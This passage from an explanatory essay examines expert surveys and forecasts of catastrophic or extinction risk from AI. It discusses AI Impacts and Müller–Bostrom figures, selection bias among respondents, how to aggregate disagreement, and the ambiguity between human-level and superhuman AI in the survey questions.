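Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave another 13% chance to an impact that was "on balance bad", which brings the total chance of a bad outcome to 31%. The most cited authors among them put the total at 21%.

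In 2023, people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about extinction from AI in general. Extinction from losing control can't be more likely, because it is just one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Perhaps naming a cause makes a disaster easier to believe in.

The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. Portfolio reports that, with three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 results by noting that four versions of the question all had medians of 5% or 10%. That supports the claim that the typical respondent doesn't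 dismiss the danger, but it doesn't support any exact figure.

Forecasters have given lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also cites the 3% figure.

Estimates of the chance of a "catastrophe" can be much higher because the word covers much more. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM, an outcome counted as a catastrophe if it involved more than $100 billion in losses, a million deaths, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy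 or privacy. AI could cause $100 billion in losses without equalling people at most tasks.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that when more than 4,000 AI researchers described their main worry in their own words, only 3% raised existential risk, while a larger group worried about controlling future AI. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' findings, because someone can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about fraud or surveillance. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, about 70% expressed substantial or extreme concern about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% who expressed that level of concern about powerful AI with the wrong goals.

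### Who answers

People who choose to take part can differ greatly from those who don't. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. Before the event, the average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average AI Impacts found among researchers in 2023. Small changes to the question and the passage of time may explain part of the difference, but people who attend an event about extinction are also likely to be worried about it.

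Interviews with insiders are also subject to selection bias. The non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje* notes that Palisade recruited the interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were over-represented.

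AI Impacts invites people to its survey based on their publications, not their opinions, and in 2023 it offered them $50, which should attract some who have no interest in the subject. Even so, a commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the invitation. The response rate was 10%, so the answers alone cannot rule this out. If 51% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of disaster, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

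Those extremes are very unlikely, and AI Impacts has checked for some kinds of bias. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to reply in 2023, but those who did were about as worried as other respondents, so their lower response rate is less likely to have distorted the result. This check doesn't rule out the possibility that worried researchers of every rank were more willing to reply. The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

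### Reading the disagreement

Experts disagree about whether AI will be safe or disastrous, and an average of their estimates can hide how far apart they are. If 90 people think a disaster is 1% likely and 10 think it is 90% likely, the mean is about 10%, although nobody in the group gave that estimate.

Disagreement among experts also gives little reason to assume the risk is negligible. If one expert says 0.4% and another says 20%, and you have no idea which to trust, weighting them equally gives about 10%. To get below 1%, you would have to be about 97% sure that the pessimist is wrong. Someone might have good arguments for being that sure, but they couldn't base it on track records, because no forecaster has a record of predicting human extinction.

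### Equality and superiority in one question

Most of these surveys provide little evidence about an AI that only equals people. Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run impact of a machine at least as good as a typical human at most professions, but presented the answers as the experts' view of how superintelligence would turn out. The answers could apply to either, because the machine's long-run impact includes the effects of whatever it leads to. AI Impacts' extinction questions refer only to "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios were unclear about what the AI could do. Katja Grace replied that it was still important to know whether most researchers considered extinction a concern.

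A simple calculation shows how much this ambiguity matters. Let $s$ be the probability that AI goes far beyond the human level. The overall probability of disaster is then

$$P = s\,P_{\text{beyond}} + (1-s)\,P_{\text{equal}}$$

where $P_{\text{beyond}}$ and $P_{\text{equal}}$ are the probabilities of disaster if AI does and does not go far beyond people. Suppose a researcher puts $s$ at 60% and $P$ at 10%, in line with the medians. If all the danger comes from superintelligence, $P_{\text{equal}}$ is zero. If all of it comes from AI that stays near the human level, $P_{\text{equal}}$ is 25%. The researcher's two answers fit either view, or anything in between. To find out which view researchers hold, a pollster would have to ask them to suppose that AI never gets much better than a skilled professional at anything, say how many copies are running, and only then ask how likely a disaster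 is.
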